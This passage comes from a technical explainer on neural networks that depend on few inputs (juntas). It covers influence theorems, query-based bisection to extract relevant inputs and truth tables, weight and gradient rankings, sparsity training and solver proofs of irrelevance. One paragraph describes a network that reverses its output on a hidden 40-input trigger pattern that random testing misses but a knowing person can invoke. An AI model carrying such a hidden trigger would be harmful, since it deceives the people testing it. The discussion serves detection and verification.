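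For a network with 100 inputs, this bound is usually too large to be informative. With K = 2 and ε = 0.1, K/ε is 20, and 2²⁰ is about a million. The O in the exponent hides a constant factor, which would have to be below a third to bring the bound under 100. Yet the running example, whose total influence is exactly 2, depends on only three inputs. The theorem is informative when d is very large and K/ε is small.

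A sharper proof would not remove the exponential. If 110 inputs are split into 22 groups of five, and the output is 1 when at least one group is all ones, then the output is 1 about half the time. Each input has influence 0.03, and the total influence is 3.5. The same construction with 44 inputs, in eleven groups of four, has total influence 2.9, so more than doubling the number of inputs raises the total only slightly.

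Majority is the standard example of a function that no small junta approximates. On 101 inputs, it returns whichever value is more common. Flipping one input changes the output only when the other 100 split evenly, which has probability 0.08, so the total influence is about 8. The best 5-junta approximation is the majority of five of the inputs, which is wrong on 42 per cent of examples. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 90 of the inputs. Blais's tester with k = 5 rejects majority after about a dozen rounds. A single unit with equal weights computes majority, so a network that adds up many equally weak cues will behave similarly.

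Friedgut's theorem also depends on balanced inputs. Filmus and Minzer give the example of the OR of 1/p inputs, each equal to 1 with probability p. With p = 0.01 there are 100 inputs, and the output is 1 about 63 per cent of the time. Re-drawing one input rarely changes the output, and the re-draw rates of all 100 inputs sum to only 0.7. But a junta that reads ten of them does no better than always answering 1, and one that reads fifty is still wrong 24 per cent of the time.

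For such inputs, Filmus and Minzer prove that low total influence makes a function close to a decision list instead, which is an ordered list of rules that each check whether a limited number of inputs are all 1. Columns that record rare events or one of many categories are such inputs, so a short list of rules may describe a network that reads them even when no small truth table does.

### Bounded polynomials of low degree

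A newer theorem applies to functions whose outputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's predicted probability. The degree m of a function is the number of inputs in its largest Fourier term. An input's influence is now the squared change in the output when that input is flipped, averaged over all examples. For a Boolean function, this agrees with the earlier definition. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a low-degree function with values between 0 and 1 must have an influential input unless it is nearly constant.

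*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proved the conjecture in November 2026. If the variance of the output is at least v, some input has influence at least (v/m)⁷, no matter how many inputs there are. A research system at the company Physical Superintelligence found the proof using an unreleased Anthropic model, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Four days after the announcement, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gave a much shorter proof that uses a special case of Turturean's main inequality, with a weaker bound of order (v/m)¹².

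Low degree and large variance are both needed. The average of 100 bits has degree 1 and lies between 0 and 1, yet each input has influence only 1/10,000. This is consistent with the theorem because the variance is also tiny, at 1/400. Majority on the same inputs has a large variance, but its degree is high. A function can therefore spread its dependence thinly over many inputs only if it barely varies or has terms that involve many inputs.

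Turturean's proof assigns each input a weight at each example, chosen so that changing any set of inputs moves the output by no more than the set's total weight. For a function of degree m, a total weight of order m² is always enough. The rest of the proof shows, without using the degree, that a function has an influential input if its total weight is this small at every example and its variance is not too small.

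The guaranteed influence is very small in practice. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates the theorem with the degree-2 function 0.1 + 0.5·x4 + 0.2·x1·x2 + 0.1·x3. Flipping x4 always changes the output by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Turturean's sharper bound, about 0.0025·v^(5/2)/m⁶, guarantees an influence of only 6 × 10⁻⁸.

A function with an influential input is also not necessarily close to a junta. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes the intended use: read the influential input, fix its value, and look for the next one until the function is nearly constant. The choice of the next input may depend on the value just read, so the result is a decision tree. The address function from the first section has degree 7, and its six address inputs have influence 1/2 each, but no small junta is close to it.

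In earlier work, Irit Dinur and three colleagues showed that a bounded function of degree m is ε-close to a junta on 2^O(m)/ε² inputs, as Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) recount in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. Larger address functions show that the number of inputs needed can grow exponentially with m, since each extra address bit raises the degree by one and doubles the number of inputs to choose from.

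### What a pass leaves open

Suppose a network computes the same function as the running example, except that its output is reversed on one example. Flipping any of the 97 inputs that are irrelevant in the running example changes the network's output on that example, so all 100 inputs are relevant and the network is not a 3-junta. A tester that makes a million queries per second for a year has less than one chance in 10¹⁶ of querying the exception. Choosing the queries cleverly does not help, because the other answers contain no information about where the exception is.

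The same is true of the network in the margin example, whose leftover weights change about one label in 10¹⁸. A tester that rules out distances above ε needs at least on the order of 1/ε queries. Blais's tester needs 14,400 queries when ε is 0.01 and 144 million when ε is 10⁻⁶, which is feasible for a small network. When ε is 10⁻¹², it needs more than 10¹⁴ queries.

Inputs that are rare in random testing can be common in use. Suppose a network reverses its output whenever 40 particular inputs match a fixed pattern. A uniformly random example matches about once in 10¹² draws, so the network will pass the test, but someone who knows the pattern can trigger the reversal every time.

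## Finding the relevant inputs by queries and filling in the truth table

A tester for k-juntas stops once it has evidence that more than k inputs matter. To learn which inputs matter and what the function is, an investigator can continue the search until it finds nothing more, following each difference in output down to a single input:

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Draw a random example x. Make a second example y that agrees with x on S and has fresh random values everywhere else. Run the network on both.
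3. If the outputs differ, bisect between x and y until they differ in only one input. Add that input to S and return to step 2.
4. If m pairs in a row show no difference, stop searching.
5. For each setting of the inputs in S, run the network once, with the other inputs at any fixed values, and write down the output.

The bisection works as in Blais's tester, but on single inputs instead of blocks. Each halfway example takes half of the differing inputs from y and everything else from x. The last two examples differ in one input and have different outputs, so that input must be relevant. Whatever the network computes, the search never adds an irrelevant input to S, and its only possible error is to miss a relevant one.

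Mossel and colleagues credit the idea to Blum and Langley, who moved from one example to the other by flipping one input at a time. If the examples differ in 50 inputs, this can take 49 queries, while bisection takes at most six. Blum later set a version as "a good homework question", which puts the input found at the top of a decision tree and starts the search again in each branch. If all branches share one set S, the search has to find each relevant input only once. According to *Attribute-Efficient Learning by Non-Adaptive Membership Queries*, a 1995 algorithm for parities by Blum and colleagues already found the relevant inputs first and then learned the function on those inputs alone.

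### The search on the running example

Here is a possible run on f(x) = (x7 AND x23) XOR x61, where f takes 100 inputs. Values are listed in the order x7, x23, x61.

| S so far | x | f(x) | y | f(y) | Input found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 61 |
| 61 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 7, 61 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 23 |

Suppose the first pair, x and y, differs in 50 inputs, and the 25 with the lowest numbers include x7 and x23 but not x61. Copying those 25 from y into x gives a new example in which x7, x23 and x61 are 0, 1 and 0, and the output is 0. Since f(y) is 1, the search keeps the new example and y. They differ in the other 25 inputs, of which only x61 is relevant, and at most five more queries isolate it.

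In the second pair, either x7 or x23 could explain the difference. If a halfway example copies x7 from y but not x23, its output is 0, so the search continues with that example and x, and ends at x7. If the example copied x23 instead, the search would find x23 and leave x7 for the next round.

Once S contains three inputs, fresh values for the other 97 never change the output, so the search stops after m more pairs. The investigator then sets the other 97 inputs to 0 and queries the eight settings of S. The outputs are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which form the last column of the truth table. With m = 37, the run takes about 120 evaluations on average: 18 for the pairs that lead to the three inputs, about 20 for the bisections, 74 for the last 37 pairs and 8 for the table.

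### Why the search can stop

The choice of m depends on how often a random pair reveals a missing input. Suppose f is a k-junta and S contains s of its relevant inputs but not the relevant input i. Because i is relevant, there are two examples that differ only in i and have different outputs. They agree on S, so for at least one setting of S, the output still depends on inputs outside S.

The random example x has that setting with probability 1/2^s. The output then depends on at most k − s further inputs, so the rarer of its two values occurs with probability at least 1/2^(k−s). As in the analysis of the tester, two independent draws of those inputs give different outputs with at least the same probability. Multiplying the two probabilities shows that a random pair gives different outputs with probability at least 1/2^k.

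The chance that m pairs in a row all fail to do so is at most (1 − 1/2^k)^m, which is less than e^(−m/2^k). Setting this bound equal to δ gives

m = 2^k ln(1/δ).

At δ = 0.01, this is about 37 pairs for k = 3, 147 for k = 5 and 1,179 for k = 8. The probability that f differs on a pair can be as low as 1/2^k. For example, if f is the AND of five inputs and S contains four of them, f differs on a pair only when those four are all 1 and the fifth changes, which has probability 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32.

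The risk δ applies to each round separately. A k-junta has at most k rounds in which an input is missing, so the risk for the whole search is at most kδ. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent for k = 5, m must rise to 199.

The rule also relies on the assumed value of k. If S grows beyond k inputs, the assumption was wrong, and the investigator should choose a larger k and m. The error is harder to notice when k is too small but S never grows beyond it. On the AND of twelve inputs, an investigator using k = 5 and m = 147 will find no difference 93 per cent of the time and conclude that the network always returns 0, which is wrong on one example in 4,096.

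### What the extraction costs

Boix-Adserà states the cost of extraction in Proposition 3.2. If the network computes a k-junta on d inputs, the number of evaluations needed to recover S and the truth table with probability at least 1 − δ is of order

k log d + 2^k log(1/δ).

The first term comes from the bisections and the second from the random queries. The method needs no data, and it works for any architecture because it does not use the weights. Apart from the evaluations, its running time is polynomial in 2^k and d.

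Bshouty and Costa (2017) prove this bound for δ up to 1/k, and a slightly different one for larger δ, in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*. The search above can take more queries because it draws new pairs in every round. For the AND of five inputs, it needs about 105 pairs on average before S is complete, and in general the number can be of order k·2^k.

Bshouty and Costa instead query one batch of random examples at the start and reuse it. In each round, they search the batch for two examples that agree on S but have different outputs. For each relevant input, there are two settings of the relevant inputs that differ only in that input and give different outputs. Taking one such pair per input gives at most 2k settings, and a batch of 2^k ln(2k/δ) random examples contains all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, one batch is enough, because whenever S is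 missing a relevant input, the pair for that input agrees on S but has different outputs.

For d = 1,000, k = 5 and δ = 0.01, the batch has 221 examples. Five bisections take at most 50 more queries and the truth table takes 32, for a total of at most 303 evaluations. By comparison, there are 8.25 × 10^12 sets of five inputs, and a program that checked a million sets per second would need 95 days to check them all. With a million inputs, the maximum number of evaluations rises only to 353.

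The functions that are hardest to learn from random examples are among the easiest to extract. With a parity of five inputs, half of all pairs give different outputs until every relevant input has been found, so about ten pairs are enough to find all five. The AND, which a network can learn much more easily than a parity, takes ten times as many pairs.

Each query in bisection depends on the answer to the one before, but networks are fastest when they evaluate many examples at once. Bshouty and Costa reduce the number of successive steps by putting the inputs into k³ random bins and giving all inputs in a bin the same value. With 1,000 inputs and k = 5, there are 125 bins of about eight inputs each. The search first finds the relevant bins. To find the relevant input within a bin, it gives each input there a different binary code, and the jth query changes the inputs whose code has a 1 in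 position j. The queries that change the output show where the relevant input's code has 1s, which identifies the input. The network can evaluate all these queries together.

In this example, two relevant inputs land in the same bin at most 8 per cent of the time. If the function is their parity, neither can then be detected, because two equal bits always have parity 0. When δ is small, Bshouty and Costa therefore try several random assignments and keep the one with the most relevant bins. This is safe because putting inputs in the same bin can never increase the number of relevant bins.

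No method could need far fewer queries. Each answer gives one bit, and it takes about 43 bits to specify five inputs out of 1,000 and 32 more to specify a table with 32 rows, so any algorithm that reliably identifies the function needs about 75 queries. Bshouty and Costa prove a general lower bound of order k log d + 2^k. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) shows that even a learner with only 80 per cent accuracy needs on the order of 2^k queries. A learner that has seen fewer than half of the rows has to guess the rest, and on a random table it will be wrong on about a quarter of all examples.

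The search also has to be random to use so few queries. If a deterministic algorithm gets the answer 0 every time, it can't rule out an AND of k inputs, some of them possibly negated, until its queries have covered every setting of every set of k inputs. Bshouty and Costa recount that this takes at least on the order of 2^k log d queries, so 2^k and log d are multiplied instead of added.

### Learn first, distill later

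Boix-Adserà concludes that the result supports a "Learn first, distill later" approach to data science, in which most of the computation goes into training a flexible model, such as a neural network, and extracting what it has learned takes comparatively little.

This does not make juntas easier to learn from data. Three hundred evaluations would be enough to extract a parity of five inputs out of 1,000 from a trained network, but training the network to compute that parity would first take a very long time.

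The network is useful as a middle step because it can label inputs that aren't in the original data. A hospital may have thousands of patient records, but it can't ask a doctor to diagnose 300 invented patients with random combinations of 1,000 measurements. A network trained on the records can label these invented patients immediately, but whether the labels are medically accurate depends on how well the network generalises to such patients.

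The extracted table reproduces every mistake the network makes. If training on the running example stops when the network has learned only to copy x61, the search correctly returns S = {61} and a table with two rows. That table describes the network exactly, but it gives the wrong answer to the task on a quarter of examples. Detecting those errors requires labelled data.

### When the network is only nearly a junta

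A trained network usually has exceptions, and these can cause the search to add unimportant inputs to S. For example, the network from the discussion of testers agrees with a 3-junta except on 0.1 per cent of examples, scattered at random. Once S contains the three important inputs, the network's outputs still differ on about 0.2 per cent of pairs. A search with m = 37 has a 7 per cent chance of finding such a pair before it stops and adding an unimportant input. Longer searches find rarer effects, including ones not worth finding, so the chance rises to 25 per cent with m = 147 and to near certainty with several thousand pairs.

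Exceptions can also cause errors in a bisection that started from a genuine difference. Each of the six or seven halfway examples has a 0.1 per cent chance of being an exception, and if one is, the search will usually end at a stray input. The simplest sign of such errors is that S changes between runs. If one run returns {7, 23, 61, 88} and the next returns {7, 14, 23, 61}, then 14 and 88 are probably strays, though both are relevant by the strict definition.

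*Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem in functions that are an OR of several ANDs. An AND of many inputs is almost never 1, but a bisection that starts from an example where the AND is 1 may end at one of its inputs. Its algorithm avoids this by searching a smoothed function, which averages the outputs over small random changes to each example.

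For a network, the investigator could replace each query with a majority vote over 25 copies of the example, each with 5 per cent of its bits flipped at random. An AND of 30 inputs that is 1 on the original example stays 1 in only 21 per cent of the copies, so the vote removes its effect. Three given inputs all keep their values in 86 per cent of copies, so the vote nearly always preserves the running example. This requires 25 times as many evaluations.

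A second sign of trouble is that a row of the table changes when the other inputs change. Suppose a network computes the running example but reverses its output when x7, x23, x61, x80 and x81 are all 1. A search with m = 37 misses x80 and x81 about 17 per cent of the time. When it does, the last row of the table is 0 if the investigator fills it in with the other 97 inputs at 0, but 1 if those inputs are at 1.

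One query per row is therefore not enough unless the network is exactly a junta. A better method is to query each row with, say, 100 random settings of the other inputs, enter the majority output in the table, and record how many of the 100 outputs agree with it. This takes 800 evaluations for k = 3 and 25,600 for k = 8. In the network above, all the outputs would agree in seven rows, and about 75 per cent would agree in the last. The table as a whole is right on 97 per cent of uniform examples, but that overall figure doesn't show that all the errors are in one row.

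| Agreement | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly below 100% in many rows | Scattered exceptions | Keep the table and report its error |
| Much lower in one or two rows | An input that matters only there | Search again with S fixed at those settings |
| Close to 50% in every row | An important input that the search missed | Continue the search with a larger m |

Searching within the bad row is much faster than repeating the whole search. With x7, x23 and x61 all fixed at 1, three in eight pairs of inputs give different outputs and lead to x80 or x81. Without that restriction, only three in 64 do. Even if all 100 answers checked in a row match, we can be only 95 per cent confident that the disagreement rate is no higher than 3 per cent.

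The investigator should also estimate the influence of each input in S by flipping it in 1,000 random examples and counting how often the output changes. For x7 in the running example, the count would be about 500, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 47 to 53 per cent for its influence. A stray input might change the output twice, which gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.7 per cent. Every relevant input of an exact 3-junta has influence of at least 25 per cent, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. Dropping the stray input adds at most half its influence to the table's error. Ghoukasian and Kratsios estimate influence without queries, from pairs of examples in the data that differ in only one input. This can work with a few inputs, but a million random strings of 100 bits will almost certainly contain no such pair.

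### Checking the table on real data

All these rates assume uniformly random examples. A lemma in *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) extends the check to any distribution. The extended check draws x from the real data and makes y by keeping x's values on S and drawing the others uniformly. If the majority table is wrong on x, then for at least half of the possible choices of y, the network's output on y matches the table and so differs from its output on x. The table's error on the real data is therefore at most twice the probability that the network's outputs on x and y differ. If 3,000 pairs show no difference, that probability is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the table's error is below 0.2 per cent.

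Comparing the table with the network directly on real examples is simpler. If they agree on about 460 examples, the error is below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, and the network supplies the labels. But pairs also help to correct the table. When the table is wrong on a real example, it takes about two random choices of y on average to find one whose output differs from the example's, and a bisection between the example and that y leads to a relevant input missing from S.

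The halfway examples in that bisection mix two sets of values and may be unlike anything in the data. A Gibbs sampler instead moves through realistic examples by redrawing one input at a time given the current values of the others. As in the random walk that Cornacchia and colleagues used for training, if the output changes after a step, the redrawn input is relevant. Kanade and Mossel (2015) prove in *MCMC Learning* that a simple algorithm learns juntas in polynomial time from the labelled steps of such a sampler, provided that the sampler's state soon becomes nearly independent of its starting point and some other standard conditions hold. The investigator first needs a model of how the inputs depend on each other, and the sampler can't separate columns that are exact copies.

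### Shortening the table to a formula

A table with 32 or 256 rows is complete but can be hard to read. Circuit designers have long used methods for replacing such tables with short formulas. Most of these methods produce an OR of ANDs. They start with one AND for each row with output 1, so the running example starts with four ANDs of three inputs each.

A Karnaugh map arranges the rows of a truth table in a grid where neighbouring cells differ in one input. The first and last columns also count as neighbours.

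| | x23 = 0, x61 = 0 | x23 = 0, x61 = 1 | x23 = 1, x61 = 1 | x23 = 1, x61 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x7 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x7 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two neighbouring 1s can share an AND that leaves out the input in which they differ. The two 1s in the top row become (NOT x7) AND x61, and the two in the second column become (NOT x23) AND x61. The 1 at the bottom right has no neighbour with a 1, so it keeps all three inputs:

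((NOT x7) AND x61) OR ((NOT x23) AND x61) OR (x7 AND x23 AND (NOT x61)).

This works by eye for up to about five inputs. The Quine–McCluskey procedure does it systematically. It merges rows that differ in one input, keeps merging the results until no more can be merged, and then chooses the smallest collection of ANDs that covers every row with output 1. The last step is a set cover problem and can become very slow. Espresso, a program that Ghoukasian and Kratsios use, improves a formula step by step and usually finds a short one, but does not guarantee the shortest. In their largest experiments, running it on all the inputs at once exceeded a three-hour limit, so they apply it only to a few influential inputs at a time. After an extraction, the table already contains only the inputs in S.

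The formula above is still longer than (x7 AND x23) XOR x61, because an OR of ANDs has no short way to express XOR. A parity of k inputs can't be shortened in this form, since no two neighbouring rows both have output 1. Writing the table as an XOR of ANDs as well can therefore give a shorter formula. The AND of a set T of inputs belongs in that formula if an odd number of the rows whose 1s all lie in T have output 1. In the running example, only {61} and {7, 23} pass this test, which gives back the original formula.

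A decision tree is another option. Guijarro, Lavin and Raghavan (1999), in *Exact learning when irrelevant variables abound*, show how to compute a smallest tree from a truth table in time polynomial in the table's size. For the running example, the smallest tree has six leaves, while the table has eight rows.

The user can also mark rows that never occur as "don't care", and the minimisation program then gives them whichever outputs make the formula shortest. Suppose x7 and x23 stand for mutually exclusive categories, so no real example has both equal to 1. If the two rows where both are 1 are marked as "don't care", the formula for the running example shrinks to x61. This shorter formula is correct on all the real data, but it no longer describes what the network does when both inputs are set to 1.

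## Using the weights to find relevant inputs and to prove the rest irrelevant

A query search can prove that an input is relevant, but not that it is irrelevant, because an untried example might still show an effect. With the weights, an investigator can also rank the inputs before running the network, and sometimes prove that an input has no effect on any of the 2^d examples.

Bisection isolates a relevant input among a million in 20 queries, but it has to start from two queries with different outputs. A ranking can help when such a pair is hard to find. For example, random queries almost never reveal the 40-input pattern that reversed a network's output in the discussion of testers, but a hidden unit that detects the pattern must have a nonzero weight on all 40 inputs.

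### The size of an input's weights

In a fully connected network, an input affects the output only through its first-layer weights, one for each hidden unit. The simplest score for an input is the norm of these weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). A norm of zero proves that the input is irrelevant, but any other value only suggests how relevant the input is.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) examined the diagonal of WᵀW, where W is the matrix of first-layer weights. Each diagonal entry is the squared norm of one input's weights. In a network trained to detect glasses in photographs of faces, the large entries corresponded to the pixels where glasses would be. For several facial attributes, the researchers trained new networks on only the 2 per cent of colour values with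 the largest entries, 553 out of 27,648. In many cases the new networks were more accurate than the originals.

These 553 positions are the same in every image, unlike Carter and colleagues' 51 pixels, so each new network is a junta on 553 colour values by construction. It helps that the faces in this dataset are roughly centred. The result doesn't show that the original networks ignored the other 98 per cent.

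An input that has no effect on the output can also have large weights. For example, the two cancelling units from the first section both compute max(0, x5 + x80). If we multiply their weights on x5 and x80 by 1,000, both inputs go to the top of the ranking, but the function stays the same. Even without cancellation, the scale of the weights is partly arbitrary, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the output unchanged.

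Weight decay removes much of this freedom, because it shrinks units that cancel and favours incoming and outgoing weights of similar size. But it doesn't help when many outputs share hidden units. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, with one output per pair. Each output should depend on only two inputs, but every hidden unit had a sizeable weight on all 100. The last layer combined the units so that the effects of the other 98 inputs mostly averaged out. First-layer norms therefore could not show which two inputs a given output needs.

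### The average gradient

The gradient ∇f(x) contains the slope of the output with respect to each input at the example x. Radhakrishnan and colleagues average its products over n examples to get the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_p) ∇f(x_p)ᵀ.

Entry i on the diagonal is the average of (∂f/∂x_i)², so the diagonal entries rank inputs by how strongly the output responds to small changes in them. The full matrix can also reveal the linear juntas defined earlier. If f depends on only k directions, every gradient lies in the subspace they span, so the matrix has rank at most k.

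For Boolean inputs, the diagonal is similar to influence but can differ from it. In the small ReLU network that computes the running example, (x7 AND x23) XOR x61, the diagonal entries are 1 for x61 and 1/4 each for x7 and x23, if we count the slope at a ReLU's corner as 0. The influences are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The entry for x7 is smaller than its influence because the slope for x7 is nonzero only when x7 and x23 are both 1, while flipping x7 changes the output whenever x23 is 1.

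In other networks the slope can miss an input altogether. The function

10·max(0, x5 − 0.45) − 10·max(0, x5 − 0.55)

is 0 at x5 = 0 and 1 at x5 = 1, and its slope is zero at both points. All the change happens between the two values that ever occur. The reverse is possible too, since |x5 − 0.5| has a slope of −1 or +1 at the two bit values but equals 0.5 at both. A milder form of the first problem affects any classifier that returns probabilities. At a predicted probability of 98 per cent, the slope of the probability is only about 2 per cent of the slope of the log-odds, so it is better to differentiate the log-odds.

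Flipping the inputs avoids all these errors, but gradients take less computation because one backward pass gives the slopes for all inputs at once. For 1,000 examples with a million inputs each, that means 1,000 backward passes instead of a billion flips.

Gradients can also reveal an unexpected dependence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick, and it was right on 90.79 per cent of test images. The AGOP diagonal was large around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22.

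### When weights and gradients disagree

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that, in a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP. For the first layer of networks trained on four facial attributes, the correlation between the two matrices was at least 0.97. Across 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85. If the proposal always held, weights and gradients would rank the inputs in the same order.

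Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a different formula that must hold once training with weight decay has converged. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to W exactly balances the pull of the weight decay, λW. Multiplying both by Wᵀ gives, for the first layer,

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ (∇ℓ_p) x_pᵀ,

where ∇ℓ_p is the gradient of the loss on example p with respect to the inputs. On the diagonal, this means that an input's squared weight norm is proportional to how fast the training loss would rise if we shrank that input towards zero in every example. An input with no effect on the loss must have zero weights, so units that cancel can't survive full convergence. Real training usually stops earlier. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the two sides of the formula were poorly correlated for most of training and matched closely only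 at the end.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a case in which the two rankings conflict. The target is 0.02·x1·x2 + x3·x4, and nearly every training example is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that example the slopes are 0.02 for x1 and x2 and zero for x3 and x4, so the AGOP ranks x1 and x2 first. But the coefficient of x3·x4 is 50 times larger, and producing it takes larger weights, so WᵀW ranks x3 and x4 first. In a trained network with ten hidden units, the cosine similarity between the AGOP and WᵀW was below 0.07, compared with 0.994 for the convergence formula. All four inputs are relevant, so a shortlist of the top two by either score would omit half of them.

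Both scores worked on parities when Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested them in a kernel method, a simpler kind of model that predicts from similarities between examples. The method fits the data, rescales the inputs using the chosen matrix, and repeats. With 50 inputs, it found the relevant inputs of parities of two, three and four using 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples respectively. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) helps explain why. In its theorem for bits, the error in the average squared slope shrinks much faster for an irrelevant input than for a relevant one, so rescaling quickly suppresses the irrelevant inputs.

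### Training a network to drop inputs

A person who controls the training can push irrelevant weights to exactly zero. Ordinary weight decay only makes them small. A group penalty adds the norms themselves, rather than their squares, to the loss:

loss + λ Σ_i ‖w_i‖,

where w_i contains all the first-layer weights of input i. The penalty pulls on a weight vector of length 0.001 as hard as on one of length 1, so it can remove an input entirely.

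Standard gradient descent tends to make weights hover around zero instead of reaching it. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) uses a smoother version of the penalty and counts a norm below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ as zero. Exact independence still requires setting those weights to zero. Doing so for 97 inputs, each either 0 or 1, changes the sum entering any hidden unit by less than 0.00002.

LassoNet, which Ismael Lemhadri and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a direct connection with weight θ_i from each input i to the output. It penalises the sum of the |θ_i| and limits the size of every first-layer weight of input i to at most M·|θ_i|, for a fixed M, so when θ_i reaches zero, those weights do too. According to *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), the method tends to select inputs that match the labels by coincidence when there are many inputs and few examples.

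Stochastic gates multiply each input by a random number between 0 and 1. In *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, the gate for input j is max(0, min(1, η_j + noise)), and training adjusts η_j along with the weights. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes η_j down. After training, *GRAFT* removes the noise, and any input with η_j ≤ 0 is multiplied by exactly zero. *SAND* (2025) points out that users can't set the number of selected inputs directly and have to try several penalty strengths.

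All three methods produce networks that are juntas by construction, without the leftover dependence on other inputs that ordinary training produces. We can't use them to learn about an already trained network, because adding the penalty produces a different network.

### Two relevant inputs among 2,048

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, tested how well such methods find the inputs that a task needs. In their XOR task, the label depends on whether two numbers lie on the same side of 0.5, and all other inputs are random. A second task labels points by whether they lie in a ring-shaped band, so each of its two relevant inputs carries some information alone. Each dataset had 1,000 examples and between 2 and 2,048 inputs. The score is the share of the two relevant inputs that a method ranked in its top two, averaged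 over the eleven sizes:

| Method | XOR | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| LassoNet | 81.8% | 34.8% |
| Relief (compares neighbouring examples) | 72.7% | 40.2% |
| Saliency maps (average size of the gradient) | 57.6% | 31.8% |
| Random forest | 54.5% | 100% |
| Mutual information (one input at a time) | 18.2% | 92.6% |
| Ranking at random | 18.2% | 18.2% |

The last row is calculated from the average score of a random ranking, which is 2/m with m inputs and so perfect when m is 2. Mutual information therefore does no better than chance on XOR, as expected of a method that scores each input separately. LassoNet scores 9/11 because it found both relevant inputs at every size up to 512 and neither at 1,024 or 2,048. Most other methods got much worse from 128 inputs on.

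The examples contain enough information to identify the two relevant inputs. If we convert each input to 0 or 1 using a threshold of 0.5, there are about 2.1 million possible pairs among the 2,048 inputs, and 30 examples would normally rule out all but the right one. The problem lies in training the network. Passemiers and colleagues found that their network could fit all 1,000 labels using 64 purely random inputs, so fitting the labels did not require finding the two that mattered.

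That also limits what the benchmark implies about gradients. A network that has memorised its labels depends on the random inputs, so a saliency map that ranks them highly may describe the network correctly even though it gets a low score on the benchmark.

### Reading a formula from the signs

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, recovered whole formulas from the weights of small networks without running the networks. Their main example has 16 inputs and 16 hidden units. Its target is an OR of eight two-input ANDs, and each input appears in exactly one AND.

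The trained weights look random unless the two inputs in each AND are placed side by side. On the hidden units that raise the output, these two inputs have nearly identical weights. For example, x3 and x11 both have positive weights on units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These units have negative biases, so a single 1 has little effect, but two 1s together activate them. Other ANDs use some of the same units, but no two ANDs share many. On the units that lower the output, the two inputs have weights of opposite sign, so those units respond when only one of the two is 1.

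In both groups, the weights of paired inputs have similar sizes. The recovery method therefore matches each input with the one whose first-layer weights, in absolute value, correlate most closely with its own. In tests on ten random formulas per setting, the method found nearly every pair whenever the network had learned the task well.

The method assumes that the formula is an OR of two-input ANDs, and the match it finds is not a proof. The training examples all had between two and six 1s. Fewer than a quarter of all 16-bit strings do, and the network may behave differently on the rest. But there are only 65,536 strings in total, and running the network on all of them takes less than a second.

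Adler and colleagues also trained networks with 32 inputs and up to 64 hidden units on ORs of four-input ANDs. Inputs that no AND used had much smaller weights than the others. Errors began when there were about as many ANDs as hidden units. By then each AND had, on average, fewer than two units on which all four of its inputs had positive weights. They report only preliminary work on deeper networks. The version published at ICLR 2026, *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, describes its fully explained networks as small.

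### Proving that an input never matters

Input i is irrelevant if

there is no x in {0,1}^d with f(x) ≠ f(x^(i)),

where x^(i) is x with input i flipped. To check this, a solver takes two copies of the network, gives them the same values on every input except i, and looks for a case in which their outputs fall on different sides of the threshold. If it finds one, the input is relevant. If it proves that none exists, the input is irrelevant on all 2^d examples.

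The solver splits the problem into cases according to which ReLU units are active. An active unit passes on its weighted sum, and an inactive one returns 0. Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear, and the solver can settle the question with linear programming plus a search over any inputs that must be 0 or 1. With 300 units there are about 10^90 combinations, too many to try, so the solver first computes bounds on each unit's weighted sum. A unit whose sum can't change sign doesn't need to be split into cases. For the others, the solver uses a looser linear approximation, and splits a unit only when the approximation is too loose to give an answer.

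The margin calculation in the section on training is a simple proof of this kind, because it bounds the total effect of the leftover weights and compares that bound with the margin.

The result also depends on how the solver computes its bounds. If it tracks only that each of the two cancelling units lies between 0 and 2, their difference could be as large as 2. A solver that keeps the formula x5 + x80 for each unit can establish that the sum is never negative, and subtracting one formula from the other gives exactly zero.

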